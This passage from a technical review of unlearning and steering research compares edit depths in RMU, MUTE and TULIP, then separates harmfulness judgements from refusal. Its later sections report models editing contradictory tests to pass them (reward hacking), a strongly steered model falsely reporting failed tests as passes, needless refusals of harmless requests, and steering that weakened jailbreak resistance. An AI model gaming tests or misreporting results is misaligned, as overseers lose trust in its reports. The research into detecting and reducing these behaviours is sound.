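Here h(t) is the activation at token t in a chosen layer, h₀(t) is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and each sum runs over the tokens in a text. The number c sets the length of the random vector, and α sets the weight of the second term.

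The first term of RMU's loss pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a meaningless vector, so that later layers receive no usable information. The second term keeps other activations near their original values, but only for the kinds of text in the retain set. Both terms depend only on internal activations and not on the model's answers, whereas ROME chooses its edit by the effect on the next word.

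### The same edit at five depths

RMU normally trains three neighbouring layers, which developers choose by trial and error. Li and colleagues trained one layer at a time. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, on questions about chemistry, history and law in seven languages. Chemistry stood in for hazardous knowledge, and history and law for knowledge worth keeping. They then applied RMU using both sets of questions, but only in English, Spanish and Portuguese. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and its last column averages all seven languages.

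| Layer trained | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, German | History and law, English | History and law, German | History and law, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 68 | 84 | 58 | 59.1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 63 | 1 | 21.9 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 75 | 35 | 44.6 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 49 | 54.7 |
| 16 | 0 | 0 | 79 | 56 | 57.3 |
| 30 | 86 | 69 | 84 | 58 | 59.1 |

Editing at layer 2 removed the model's chemistry knowledge, but also nearly all its German history and law knowledge. Editing at layer 30 removed no knowledge of chemistry or anything else. Edits at layers 9 and 16 removed the chemistry knowledge in every language and left most other knowledge intact.

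The damage shrinks steadily with depth, as the toy model would suggest. Forgetting, however, is almost complete up to layer 16 and absent at layer 30. Li and colleagues argue that early layers handle basic language processing, so disturbing them affects everything. By layer 30, they argue, the earlier layers have already retrieved the answer, and little remains except to put it into words.

The damage at layer 2 was uneven across languages. History and law scores fell by 25% to 38% of their original values in English, Spanish and Portuguese, and by 84% to 100% in German, French, Hindi and Italian. The retain term protected only the first three languages, so the collapse in the other four was due partly to missing protection and partly to the depth of the edit. Adding German text to the retain set might have prevented much of it. Edits at later layers didn't require this addition. At layer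 16, German scores fell by only two points without it. One advantage of editing a middle layer may be that protecting a few languages also protects the rest.

The study also concerns recently learned answers. Before fine-tuning, the model got only 12% of the English chemistry questions and 5% of the history and law questions right, and the researchers fine-tuned and tested it on the same questions. Editing might affect knowledge from a model's original training differently.

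### Finding layers that languages share

Li and colleagues turned these results into a method called MUTE, which uses two measures to look for layers where a question has a similar representation in every language.

The first is centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each language, it measures how similar the activations are for every pair of questions in a set. Two languages get a high score if their patterns of similarity match. MUTE averages this score over all pairs of languages.

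The second measures how far a layer groups text by language:

LRDS = S_same − S_different

S_same is the average similarity between two questions in the same language, and S_different is the average between two questions in different languages. In both cases, the two questions have different meanings. A score near 0 means that sharing a language has little effect on how similar the questions are.

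A layer qualifies if its CKA is at least the network average and its LRDS is no more than a chosen multiple of the lowest LRDS in any layer. In Llama, layers 8 to 23 qualify. For RMU, MUTE picks layer 9, the earliest layer where CKA peaks, on the theory that later layers are less likely to rebuild the concept after an early disturbance.

Training layer 9 lowered the chemistry score to 1.3% on average and kept history and law at 54.7%. The results were almost the same when the training languages were German, French and Italian. *Gradient ascent*, which trains the model to make the right answers less likely, did much worse when applied to all layers. At one learning rate, it removed the chemistry knowledge but cut history and law to 20%, while at a lower rate it preserved history and law but left chemistry at 56%.

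MUTE therefore finds a workable layer in Llama, though not the best of the five, since editing layer 16 removed more of the target knowledge and preserved more of the rest. The method did worse on Qwen2.5-7B, where it chose layer 19. Editing that layer lowered the chemistry score from an average of 42.6% to 15.8%, whereas editing layer 12, which MUTE had ruled out, lowered it to 1.6% and preserved only slightly less history and law (11.7% against 13.3%). The chemistry score was still 28.2% after editing layer 15, which lies between the two, so forgetting did not change steadily with depth.

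In a third model, BLOOM, scores on history and law averaged under 8% before unlearning, so they had little room to fall. Unlearning at layer 2 gave almost the same results as at the chosen layer 5, while layer 15, in the middle of the network, preserved the least performance. Developers also have to set the LRDS multiple by inspecting each model's curves, and the values ranged from 1.5 to 4.4. The evidence that shared representations explain why some layers work better is therefore fairly weak outside Llama.

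### Matching edits for strength

Li and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment with two other methods. SimNPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answers, adjusting for their length. SLUG makes one large change along the gradient to the attention weights of a single layer. Each table cell gives average accuracy on chemistry, then on history and law.

| Depth | RMU | SimNPO | SLUG |
|---|---|---|---|
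| Layer 2 (3 for SLUG) | 1.0 / 21.9 | 0.7 / 55.3 | 0 / 0 |
| Layer 9 | 1.3 / 54.7 | 0 / 58.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Layer 16 (18 for SimNPO, 20 for SLUG) | 0 / 57.3 | 4.0 / 57.7 | 35.4 / 31.4 |
| Layer 30 | 74.0 / 59.1 | 68.9 / 58.1 | 75.0 / 59.7 |

With SimNPO, training layer 2 removed the chemistry knowledge and did little harm. Scores on German history and law fell only from 58% to 51%. At layer 3, the average was 60.4%, slightly higher than before unlearning. But SLUG destroyed all the tested knowledge at layer 9, where the other two methods had worked well. Depth alone therefore does not explain the collapse at layer 2, which came from using RMU there with those settings.

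Li and colleagues chose each method's settings by performance at the target layer, then used those settings at every layer. But the same settings can produce edits of very different strength at different layers. A change at layer 2 passes through 30 more layers, any of which can amplify it, compared with only two for a change at layer 30.

A fairer comparison would match the edits by what they achieve. Let F(l, s) be the amount of forgetting from an edit of strength s at layer l, and D(l, s) the damage. For each layer, a researcher would find the strength s_l that gives the same forgetting,

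F(l, s_l) = F*

and then compare D(l, s_l) across layers. By this standard, the lack of damage at layer 30 is no evidence that late edits are clean, since the edit had no effect of any kind. Layers 2, 9 and 16 all produced nearly complete forgetting, so comparing them is more reasonable. Yet accuracy can't fall below zero, so an edit at layer 2 that was far too strong would get the same chemistry score as one that was just strong enough.

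Li and colleagues varied the learning rate, the regularisation and the number of training steps, and report that layer 30 still failed. But late layers can learn to withhold an answer, since Guo and colleagues' edits to the extraction stage brought accuracy on the original prompt down to zero. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) also point to a variant of RMU that adjusts its push to the size of each activation, and say that this makes RMU effective at later layers too. The failure at layer 30 may therefore be specific to training only that layer with the objectives Li and colleagues used.

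Li and colleagues also take the logit lens as evidence that a middle-layer edit removes knowledge, but the edit may only have hidden it. Training at layer 9 lowered the lens's probability for correct English chemistry answers from 29.4% to 1.5%. However, RMU changed the weights of only one layer, so any facts stored in the other 31 were still there. A scrambled activation would make them undetectable with the lens, and the study didn't test whether relearning could recover them.

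### One layer for each answer

Kim and colleagues doubt that any single layer suits a whole forget set. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, and a second copy, the *oracle*, on the same data without the authors to be forgotten.

They then ran the oracle on questions about those authors and, at one layer, replaced its activation at the last token with the first model's. The oracle predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly without this transplant, presumably because many of them were ordinary words, and all of them with it. Success in the last few layers is unsurprising because hardly any computation remains there. How early the transplant starts to work is more informative, and this varied widely from one answer to another.

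Kim and colleagues conclude that a model first forms an answer and then reads it out, and that unlearning should disrupt only the first stage. Since a developer has no oracle, their method, TULIP, estimates the boundary with the logit lens. It takes the earliest layer from which the right token stays at the top of the list until the end. The forgetting loss at that layer is

L_forget = average of cos²(h, w)

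where h is the activation after the model's usual final rescaling, and w is the token's direction in the matrix that produces word scores. Driving the cosine to zero removes the part of the activation that promotes the token. A second term keeps the activations for retained text close to the originals at every layer. Like ROME, then, TULIP edits the inside of the network but defines the edit by its effect on a word.

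When Kim and colleagues used one fixed layer for every answer, forgetting worked best near the second-to-last layer. Li and colleagues' experiment changed different weights, so its result doesn't necessarily conflict with this one, though the two look like opposites. The layer number alone isn't enough to describe an edit, because a TULIP loss at layer 30 trains all the layers up to and including layer 30, while MUTE would train only layer 30.

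Choosing the layer for each answer did better still. The main score, *forget quality*, is the p-value of a test for differences between the unlearned model and the oracle, so higher is better. With 5% of the TOFU questions to forget, TULIP scored 0.89, compared with 0.14 for RMU and 0.54 for LUNAR, which pushes activations towards refusal. TULIP and RMU both scored 0.94 for utility on other questions, and LUNAR scored 0.84. However, on a 3B Llama model with 10% of the questions to forget, LUNAR had higher forget quality than TULIP (0.37 against 0.16), though lower utility.

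Another of their experiments bears more directly on side effects. They took existing methods, kept each one's objective, and applied it at the layer that TULIP had picked for each answer:

| Measure and place | RMU | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality, usual place | 0.088 | 0.394 | 0.003 |
| Forget quality, TULIP's layers | 0.394 | 0.545 | 0.112 |
| Utility, usual place | 0.942 | 0.859 | 0.875 |
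| Utility, TULIP's layers | 0.937 | 0.945 | 0.940 |

NPO and SimNPO normally apply their loss at the output, so moving it to an earlier layer meant that the last layers were not edited. With both methods, the model then forgot more and suffered less damage, so a weaker edit can't explain the reduced damage. These are single runs, but they suggest that changing late layers can do harm. Every answer passes through the last layers, so damage there affects all answers.

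The objective mattered too. At the same layers, TULIP's own loss reached a forget quality of 0.997, well above NPO's 0.545.

### Whether toxicity needs a different depth

The best depth for editing facts might not suit other kinds of unwanted behaviour. Atil and colleagues tested this with toxic language in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo3-7B. They had already modified RMU to remove dangerous knowledge, but reusing that objective on toxic text reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%.

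They then trained a probe for toxicity at several layers of Llama. The directions differed a lot between layers, with most pairs having a cosine similarity below 0.5, although the late layers agreed more closely. They therefore gave each layer its own direction and trained the model to minimise

L_forget = average of Σ (hᵢ · dᵢ)²

where hᵢ is the activation at the last token in layer i, dᵢ is the probe's direction there, and the sum runs over the chosen layers. With three early, three middle and three late layers, this objective cut toxicity by 6% to 24%.

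Experiments on Llama also compared different sets of layers. One or two layers made little difference, while sets of three or more usually helped. The best sets tended to include middle and later layers. The choice of layers mattered nearly as much as the number, and the effect of a set was not simply the sum of its layers' individual effects.

This suggests that toxicity needs a broader and somewhat later edit than chemistry. But the two are hard to compare, because the toxicity edits used a different objective, changed more layers, and took their direction from a probe instead of a random draw. The layer test also covered only one model. In Olmo, the late layers became more aligned with the toxicity direction during training, but toxic output still fell, so the late layers can't fully explain the drop.

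The researchers checked for damage with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They multiplied the share of non-toxic output by MMLU accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as 0. The new method raised this combined score from 0.34 to 0.43 on Llama, but by only 0.02 or 0.03 on the other three models. MMLU would also miss some likely side effects, because it tests subjects such as history and physics. For example, a model that no longer represents abuse might fail to recognise it in a message that a user has received.

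So the best depth may well depend on what a developer wants to remove. To confirm this, researchers would have to remove a fact and a behaviour at every depth, using the same objective and edits of equal strength.

### Depth and causal position

Even a perfectly matched comparison of layers would not show whether upstream concepts are riskier to edit. At layer 2, a model has probably not yet formed much of a concept of chemistry, so RMU disturbs whatever the layer has computed so far from the words. Most later processing depends on that, including processing about unrelated subjects such as German history.

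Many outputs can depend on a late representation too. Li and colleagues describe the deep layers as specialised for producing a particular language. Suppressing the features that make a model write German would be a very late edit, but it would ruin every answer in German. By contrast, the representation of an obscure athlete's name forms early, and few answers depend on it.

The layer comparisons above can't separate the effect of causal position from that of depth, because they all vary the layer and keep the unwanted material the same. A researcher could separate the two by editing two concepts in the same layer, one with many known dependents and one with few. If the first edit did more damage at equal strength, causal position would matter apart from depth.

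### Damage by distance from the target

Damage also depends on how the other knowledge relates to the target. In *PREUNLEARN*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten topics and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each. They ran three unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and measured the change in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text.

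Gradient ascent on Llama raised perplexity to 5.2 times its original value on the passages to be forgotten, 3.8 times on other passages about the same topic, and 2.4 times on passages about different topics. The order was the same for every method and both models, but the size of the increases varied greatly. With the two gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, perplexity on the passages to be forgotten rose to only 1.05 to 1.65 times its original value.

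To express how much damage leaks from the forget set f to another set e, Su and colleagues use the ratio

ρ = log(PPL_e after / PPL_e before) / log(PPL_f after / PPL_f before)

A ρ of 0 means no leakage, and a ρ of 1 means that the edit damaged both sets equally. The Llama averages give a ρ of about 0.81 for the same topic and 0.54 for other topics. Multiple-choice questions gave a similar result: accuracy fell by 9.3 points on the target, 3.6 on the same topic and 2.9 on other topics. Most of the damage to related passages therefore also occurred in unrelated ones. Gradient ascent has no retain term, which probably explains much of this shared damage.

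Developers can predict some of the leakage before training. Su and colleagues fitted regression models to simple properties of the two sets of text, such as their length and the distance between their average embeddings. On a topic left out of the fitting, the best model for each setting explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in ρ. Properties that compared the two sets were more useful than properties of either set alone. *What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) also describes damage as concentrated near the forget set, and its method trains more on the retained examples most at risk.

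However, distance in meaning only partly predicts side effects. At layer 2, Li and colleagues' edit did far more harm to German history text than to English history text, although RMU had trained on English chemistry. A measure of topic wouldn't have predicted that. The German text differed from the forget set in both subject and language, but the retain term didn't protect it.

### Side effects of steering

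Unlearning studies mostly count lost knowledge. In *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), the researchers looked for changes in other behaviours. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests, to hallucinate less, or to show less social bias, and tested the models on behaviours they had not steered. They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

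(y_steered − y) / (1 − y)

where y is the original score. *Entanglement* measures how far the other behaviours moved.

The most effective of the five methods removes a difference-in-means direction throughout the network, and it also caused the most entanglement. A related method that acts at one layer was moderately effective, with notably less entanglement. This fits the idea that broader edits have larger intended effects and larger side effects, but the single-layer method also moves activations towards a typical value instead of zero, which may explain some of the difference.

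Reasoning and answers to common misconceptions, which earlier studies usually checked, changed fairly little. Flattery and the model's tendency to describe itself as human changed more. Siu and colleagues suggest that these behaviours share mechanisms for interpreting the prompt. If so, steering against bias could also alter flattery, a seemingly unrelated behaviour, through a common upstream cause.

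Side effects also fell when the researchers steered only on prompts whose activations resembled the target behaviour, and effectiveness usually dropped only slightly. Limiting when an edit acts can therefore reduce side effects without changing where it acts. The experiments give little information about depth, because the researchers searched for a steering layer only between 25% and 80% of the way through the network.

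Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, asked whether developers can tell in advance which features will steer cleanly. Duan added 300 SAE features, one at a time, in each of four models and counted how many features in a later layer changed noticeably. For a small push of strength α along feature f, the change in a later feature j is roughly

Δuⱼ ≈ α ∇uⱼ · d_f

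where d_f is the direction of the steered feature and ∇uⱼ is the direction to which feature j is most sensitive. A feature should therefore disturb many others if its direction overlaps with many of these sensitive directions.

In Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-70M, the size of a feature's direct effect on word scores was the best single predictor of how many other features editing it disturbed, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.39. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor was how closely the feature's direction resembled those of its neighbours. The Llama and Pythia results seem to count against choosing features by their effect on the output, since features with larger direct effects also tended to disturb more of the other features.

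But strength may again explain the difference, because a feature with a longer direction pushes the model harder and so changes more of everything. Duan adjusted for this by dividing the number of disturbed features by the total change in word scores. On new text, Llama features that a combined set of predictors had rated as clean scored 0.209 on this measure, against 0.281 for those rated as messy. When the ratings used only direct effects on word scores, the difference was not significant. Duan steered each model at only one layer, so the study can't show whether early features are messier than late ones.

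Counting disturbed features would also be a poor way to compare upstream and downstream edits. Swapping Texas for California worked by changing later features, and each of those changes would count as collateral damage. Promoting "Sacramento" directly could score much better.

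## Editing a judgement or editing the response to it

Researchers can steer an upstream concept, separately steer the response that normally follows from it, and compare how the model behaves instead of counting disturbed features. They have done this for refusing requests and cheating on tests. In each case the upstream concept is a kind of judgement, either that a request is harmful or that a task is going badly.

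Unwanted behaviour can come from a wrong judgement or from a wrong response to a correct one. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. It may have misclassified the request as dangerous, or it may have classified it as harmless and refused anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, but the first calls for editing the judgement and the second for editing the response to it.

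### Where a model represents harm and refusal

A chat model's prompt ends with a few markers, after the user's last word, that close the user's turn and open the model's. Researchers had previously found a *refusal direction* in the activations, usually by looking at the prompt's last token. Adding this direction makes a model refuse, and many researchers assumed that it also represented harmfulness.

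Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested that assumption by comparing a model's activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt. At each position, they found two clusters of activations for requests the model had handled correctly, one for harmful requests it refused and one for harmless requests it answered. Then they checked which cluster the activations for requests it had handled wrongly were closer to.

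| Mistake | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a harmless request | Harmless, answered | Harmful, refused |
| Answered a harmful request | Harmful, refused | Harmless, answered |

At the end of the request, the activations group by whether it is harmful, but a few tokens later they group by what the model is about to do.

This gives two directions, each the difference between two average activations:

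d_harm = μ_harmful − μ_harmless, at the end of the request

d_refuse = μ_refused − μ_answered, at the end of the prompt

In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1. But directions taken from different token positions could differ for many reasons, so Zhao and colleagues also compared how each one affects the model.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

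Adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question to the request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't.

For a request about making a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the model now judged the request harmful. Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

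This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the judgement. If it only promoted refusal, it should have pushed the model towards "No". The evidence that refusal steering does not change the judgement is weaker, because "No" is also a word of refusal. The model could answer "No" because it still judged the cake harmless, or because the steering pushed it towards negative words. An example in Zhao and colleagues' slides suggests that the second effect occurs. Adding the refusal direction for a harmful request also gave "No", which is the wrong answer, and they take this as a sign that the direction triggers words that express refusal.

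Asking the model the opposite question, whether the request is safe, would help. It would answer "Yes" if its judgement about the cake were unchanged, while a push towards refusal would give "No". For now, the clusters are better evidence that a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless, because they come from ordinary mistakes without any steering.

### Correcting needless refusals

When a model correctly judges a request harmless but refuses it anyway, changing the judgement is the wrong fix. Subtracting the harmfulness concept might still stop the refusal, but it could also make the model treat dangerous requests as harmless. The model might then leave out warnings, or give a wrong answer when someone asks whether a plan is safe. Editing the refusal instead would leave the judgement available for these other uses.

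Sometimes the fault lies further upstream. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) measured how sensitive the refusal direction was to activations in early layers. For a prompt about hugging, the most influential feature was one for sexual content. If the model refuses because it misclassifies a hug as sexual, suppressing refusal would leave that error in place. Suppressing the sexual-content feature on every prompt would be too broad, though, because the model presumably needs it to recognise requests that really are sexual.

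Refusal also has more than two stages. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) describe how a model detects harm, forms a refusal signal, and then expresses that signal in late layers, where the model's persona affects whether it is expressed. A needless refusal could start at any of these stages.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, tried to reduce needless refusals with five steering methods on four models. One method compares three kinds of request: harmful, harmless, and *pseudo-harmful*, meaning that they only sound dangerous. It computes

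f = μ_pseudo − μ_harmless

t = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

w = f − (f · t̂) t̂

where t̂ is t scaled to length 1. The last step removes from f whatever it shares with t, so that w contains what is peculiar to requests that only sound dangerous. The method then removes w from the model's activations. In the table, each cell gives the score before and after steering. The first column is the share of pseudo-harmful requests that the model answered, on a benchmark not used to find the directions.

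| Model | Pseudo-harmful requests answered | Safe replies to harmful requests | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.43 → 1.00 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.55 → 0.54 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.52 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.93 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Llama 3B | 0.64 → 0.92 | 0.95 → 0.96 | 0.49 → 0.51 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.35 → 0.55 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.29 → 0.29 |

By these measures, the correction is large and narrow, but all five methods left all four models more vulnerable to deliberate attempts to bypass their safeguards. An edit that looks narrow on ordinary requests can therefore have wider effects on unusual ones, much as fact edits that pass a paraphrase test fail under other kinds of question.

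The method isn't designed to separate judgement from response, so we can't tell from its success which of them it changed. The other four methods come closer to editing the response, because they contrast answering with refusing on the same pseudo-harmful requests.

A developer can also read the judgement without editing it. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies requests by the harmfulness cluster they fall into. It performed about as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained for this job, and was particularly good at recognising needless refusals. The harmfulness signal also stayed largely the same when further training changed what a model refused. One possible repair is to suppress refusal only when this signal is low. *HARC* (2026) instead uses fine-tuning to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions, so that the response follows the judgement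 more closely.

### The sense that a task is going badly

A similar choice arises with cheating on tests, a form of reward hacking. A model that keeps failing a test may start to represent the task as going badly and then cheat. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) steered that representation.

They built the direction without examples of cheating. Each model wrote short stories about 50 tasks, such as tuning an old piano or merging two versions of a program. In some stories the work advanced, and in others every fix broke something else. The instructions forbade stating how the task was going or mentioning anyone's feelings. The direction is the average activation for stories where the work went badly minus the average for stories where it went well, with components common in neutral dialogue removed.

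As a check, they showed the models a failed test with a sentence that gave the number of times the fix had failed and the number of seconds the test had taken. Activity along the direction rose with the number of failures but not with the number of seconds. The rise levelled off at around ten failures.

The main experiments used ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks with contradictory tests. The honest response is to report that no correct program can pass, but many models edit the tests instead, even though the instructions forbid it. In Qwen3.6-27B, activity along the direction rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the length of the activation vector over the ten turns before the model first edited a test. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points. After the model cheated, the activity fell to 0.8%, close to its level on solvable tasks.

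The model did not start cheating at a fixed level of activity. In 73% of the honest runs, activity at some point reached the level at which the model cheated in other runs. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues describe this activity as pressure that makes cheating more likely.

### A useful dose and a harmful one

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested for a causal effect by adding or subtracting the direction at layer 51. They expressed the steering strength as a fraction of the activation vector's length. The table shows the results on a task where the unsteered model nearly always cheated. The last column gives, for runs without cheating, the share of replies to a failed submission in which the model pointed out that the tests contradicted each other.

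| Strength | Runs with cheating | Replies that noted the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | – |
| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

On a second task, adding the direction raised the model's cheating rate from 41% of runs to 75% at a strength of 0.125 and to 87% at 0.25.

The fall from 97% to 39% looks like a real improvement. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but kept submitting honest fixes for longer. When it did cheat, it first edited a test at a median of turn 62, compared with turn 45 without steering.

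The fall to zero is much less useful, because the model may have believed it had already succeeded and so had no reason to cheat. At that strength, in 13 of 20 runs, it repeatedly reported that a test had passed, even right after receiving a message that the test had failed. In one reply, it took the letter that marks a failed test as confirmation of a pass.

Ordinary checks would have made this edit look fairly safe, because a model that expects to pass without good reason will often pass anyway when the task is solvable. At the same edit strength, the model solved the non-contradictory version of the task in all 20 attempts, and its scores fell by 5.8 points on a set of maths problems and 3.7 on a general knowledge test.

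The damage resembles the toy model's loss of gentleness, except that here the good and bad effects didn't shrink at the same rate. A moderate edit removed more than half of the cheating with little effect on the model's recognition of the problem. A developer could use an edit of that strength, but would have to measure both cheating and recognition to find it.

Strong steering may affect more than the model's perception of failure. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues found that the words the direction suppressed most included "ready", "confirm" and the Chinese for "no error". Subtracting the direction promotes those words, so strong steering may also push the model directly towards reporting success.

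### How specific the effect is

Several other directions reduced cheating on the same Qwen task. The table gives the rate with each one subtracted at a strength of 0.25.

| Direction subtracted | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Task going badly | 39% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task is hard but progressing | 77% |
| Task is impossible | 80% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |

Steering along a random direction did not change the rate. Nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing a test, so some of the reduction may come from steering the model towards or away from emotional content in general.

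Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also split their direction into the part that 53 emotion directions could account for and the remainder. At equal strength, the emotional part reduced cheating to 33% and the remainder to 70%. This suggests a way to correct the model's response without changing its judgement that the task is going badly, which is usually right. They conclude that developers should aim for models that recognise failure without the accompanying pressure. But steering strongly against desperation also disrupted the model's recognition of failure, so subtracting an emotion isn't guaranteed to leave the judgement intact.

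Anthropic had already found that steering Claude towards desperation made it cheat more and steering it towards calm made it cheat less, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In some cases the reasoning that led to the cheating looked methodical and showed no sign of desperation, so developers who watched only the output would have missed the upstream cause.

The results for other models are mixed. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting the task-going-badly direction lowered cheating on an ImpossibleBench task from 42% to 20%, and adding it raised the rate to 56%. The direction had no significant effect on a set of business tasks in which the model could copy a competitor's work. The instructions for those tasks did not clearly forbid copying, and Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the direction matters only when a model knowingly breaks a rule.

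In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the direction reduced cheating on a programming problem from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random directions reduced it further, to 1 run in 146. That random direction made the model reason for about three times as long, and the model then solved the problem honestly much more often. The reduction in this model therefore can't be attributed to the concept.

Even in Qwen, the doses that worked were about ten times as large as the natural rise along the direction before a cheat. The direction can therefore control cheating, but ordinary changes along it probably explain only part of why the model cheats. Che and Li's feature for unfamiliar names raised the same problem.

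### Steering the idea of a shortcut

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, steered a concept closer to the act of cheating. They used 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, in which the speaker takes a shortcut in one sentence but not in the other. In one pair, someone paid per support ticket closed either closes tickets without fixing anything or fixes the underlying problem. They averaged the difference in activations across the pairs to get a shortcut direction.

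They then trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B by reinforcement learning on programming problems, and let the models change the function that tested their answers. After training, Phi cheated 99.9% of the time and Llama 78.9%. The shortcut direction tracked this behaviour closely, and more consistently than directions for deception or for awareness of being tested.

Removing the shortcut direction while the models generated their attempts reduced cheating to 72.3% in Phi and 53.4% in Llama. Using the same direction to change the reward worked much better, with rates of 24.9% and 15.1%. In this version, Wu and Tang score how strongly each attempt expresses the shortcut direction compared with other attempts in its group, and call the result z. If z is above 0, the reward r becomes

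r′ = r · (1 − α σ(z))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and α sets the size of the penalty. They used α = 2. Since σ(z) is above 0.5 for any positive z, the new reward is then negative. A successful cheat normally earns 3.5 points, but with z = 1 it would earn about −1.6. With α = 1, it would still earn about 0.9, so cheating would remain worthwhile when honest solutions are rare. This probably explains why Phi's cheating rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and only 24.9% at α = 2.

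The training change also restored some of the models' ability to solve problems honestly. Phi solved 12.0% of the test problems after training with the penalty, 1.2% after training without it, and 15.2% after training without permission to change the tests.

The comparison supports the view that the training target matters, because the same direction was far more effective in the reward than as a steering vector. But it gives little evidence that the internal concept was essential. The rates also fell, to 31.6% and 23.6%, when a second language model read the attempts and penalised those that looked like cheating. When Wu and Tang subtracted a penalty from the reward instead of multiplying, their method did much worse, at 64.8% and 47.8%.

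### Steering towards or away from the hack

The most direct approach is to find a direction for hacking itself. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, did this in Qwen3.5-27B, using passages in which the model committed to a hack and passages in which it considered one and declined. They compared each kind with the rest of the model's reasoning, then subtracted one result from the other:

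u = (v̂_hack − v̂_decline) / ‖v̂_hack − v̂_decline‖

The subtraction matters because the two kinds of passage share a lot, including their tendency to come late in the reasoning, just before the model acts. Meek and colleagues suspect that they also share pressure to finish the task. If so, u leaves out some of the pressure that the task-going-badly direction captures and keeps what separates a model that gives in from one that doesn't.

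They used u at layer 35 in a more selective way than ordinary steering. If p = u · h is the activity along the direction, *activation capping* applies

h ← h − max(0, p − τ) u

The edit reduces any activity above the threshold τ to τ and leaves the rest unchanged. Ordinary steering would shift the activity at every token by the same amount, including tokens where the model is reasoning honestly.

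Without steering, the model cheated on 27% of impossible problems and solved 75% of the original ones. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less without significantly changing the solve rate. The best result, 0% cheating and an 82% solve rate, came from adding a vector trained to make specific passages of hacking less likely and honest alternatives more likely. A list of principles in the prompt did nearly as well, cutting cheating to 2%, though Meek and colleagues expect prompts to become less reliable over long tasks.

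These directions also worked outside programming. Steering substantially reduced hacking on 309 written tasks, after Meek and colleagues used another 91 to reset the thresholds. The trained vectors for these tasks also used a new set of honest answers as targets, so they are weaker evidence of transfer.

In another test, the model wrote stories in which a character had to answer an awkward question. Steering towards hacking made the characters lie more, and steering away made them somewhat more honest. A direction that only controlled edits to test files shouldn't have this effect. The words most closely tied to u included "trick" and "disguise", so u may represent something broader about dishonesty, which would make it an upstream concept for other behaviours.

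### Why the rates don't give a ranking

In both pairs, the upstream edit changed both the model's assessment of its situation and its response. Adding harmfulness made it call a cake dangerous, and subtracting too much of the sense of failure made it call a failed test a pass. This is a reason to edit the response first when the original assessment is correct, as it is for a harmless recipe the model refuses or a test that is impossible to pass. An upstream edit makes more sense when the assessment is wrong, or when a moderate edit can change the assessment's influence without erasing the assessment.

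The cheating rates don't show which edit is stronger. Editing the task-going-badly direction at a moderate dose reduced cheating from 97% to 39%, and capping the hacking direction reduced it from 27% to 3%. Capping the hacking direction produced the larger relative reduction, 89% compared with 60%, but it divided the odds of cheating by only about 12, while the task-going-badly edit divided them by about 50. The task-going-badly result also comes from a different model and a single task with an exceptionally high cheating rate.

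The layers of the three directions don't follow the supposed causal order either. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues steered the supposed cause at layer 51, while Meek and colleagues steered the hack at layer 35 of a closely related model. Each direction also transferred to tasks quite different from the material used to find it, so transfer alone doesn't favour the upstream concept.

The studies also checked for different side effects. Meek and colleagues measured how often the steered model solved ordinary problems and how often it made honest submissions on impossible ones. A model that mistook failures for passes could do well on both measures. To compare the edits fairly, researchers would need to test both steering directions in one model, adjust them to reduce cheating by the same amount, and then ask the model after each failed test whether it had passed.

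## Editing the persona behind broad misalignment

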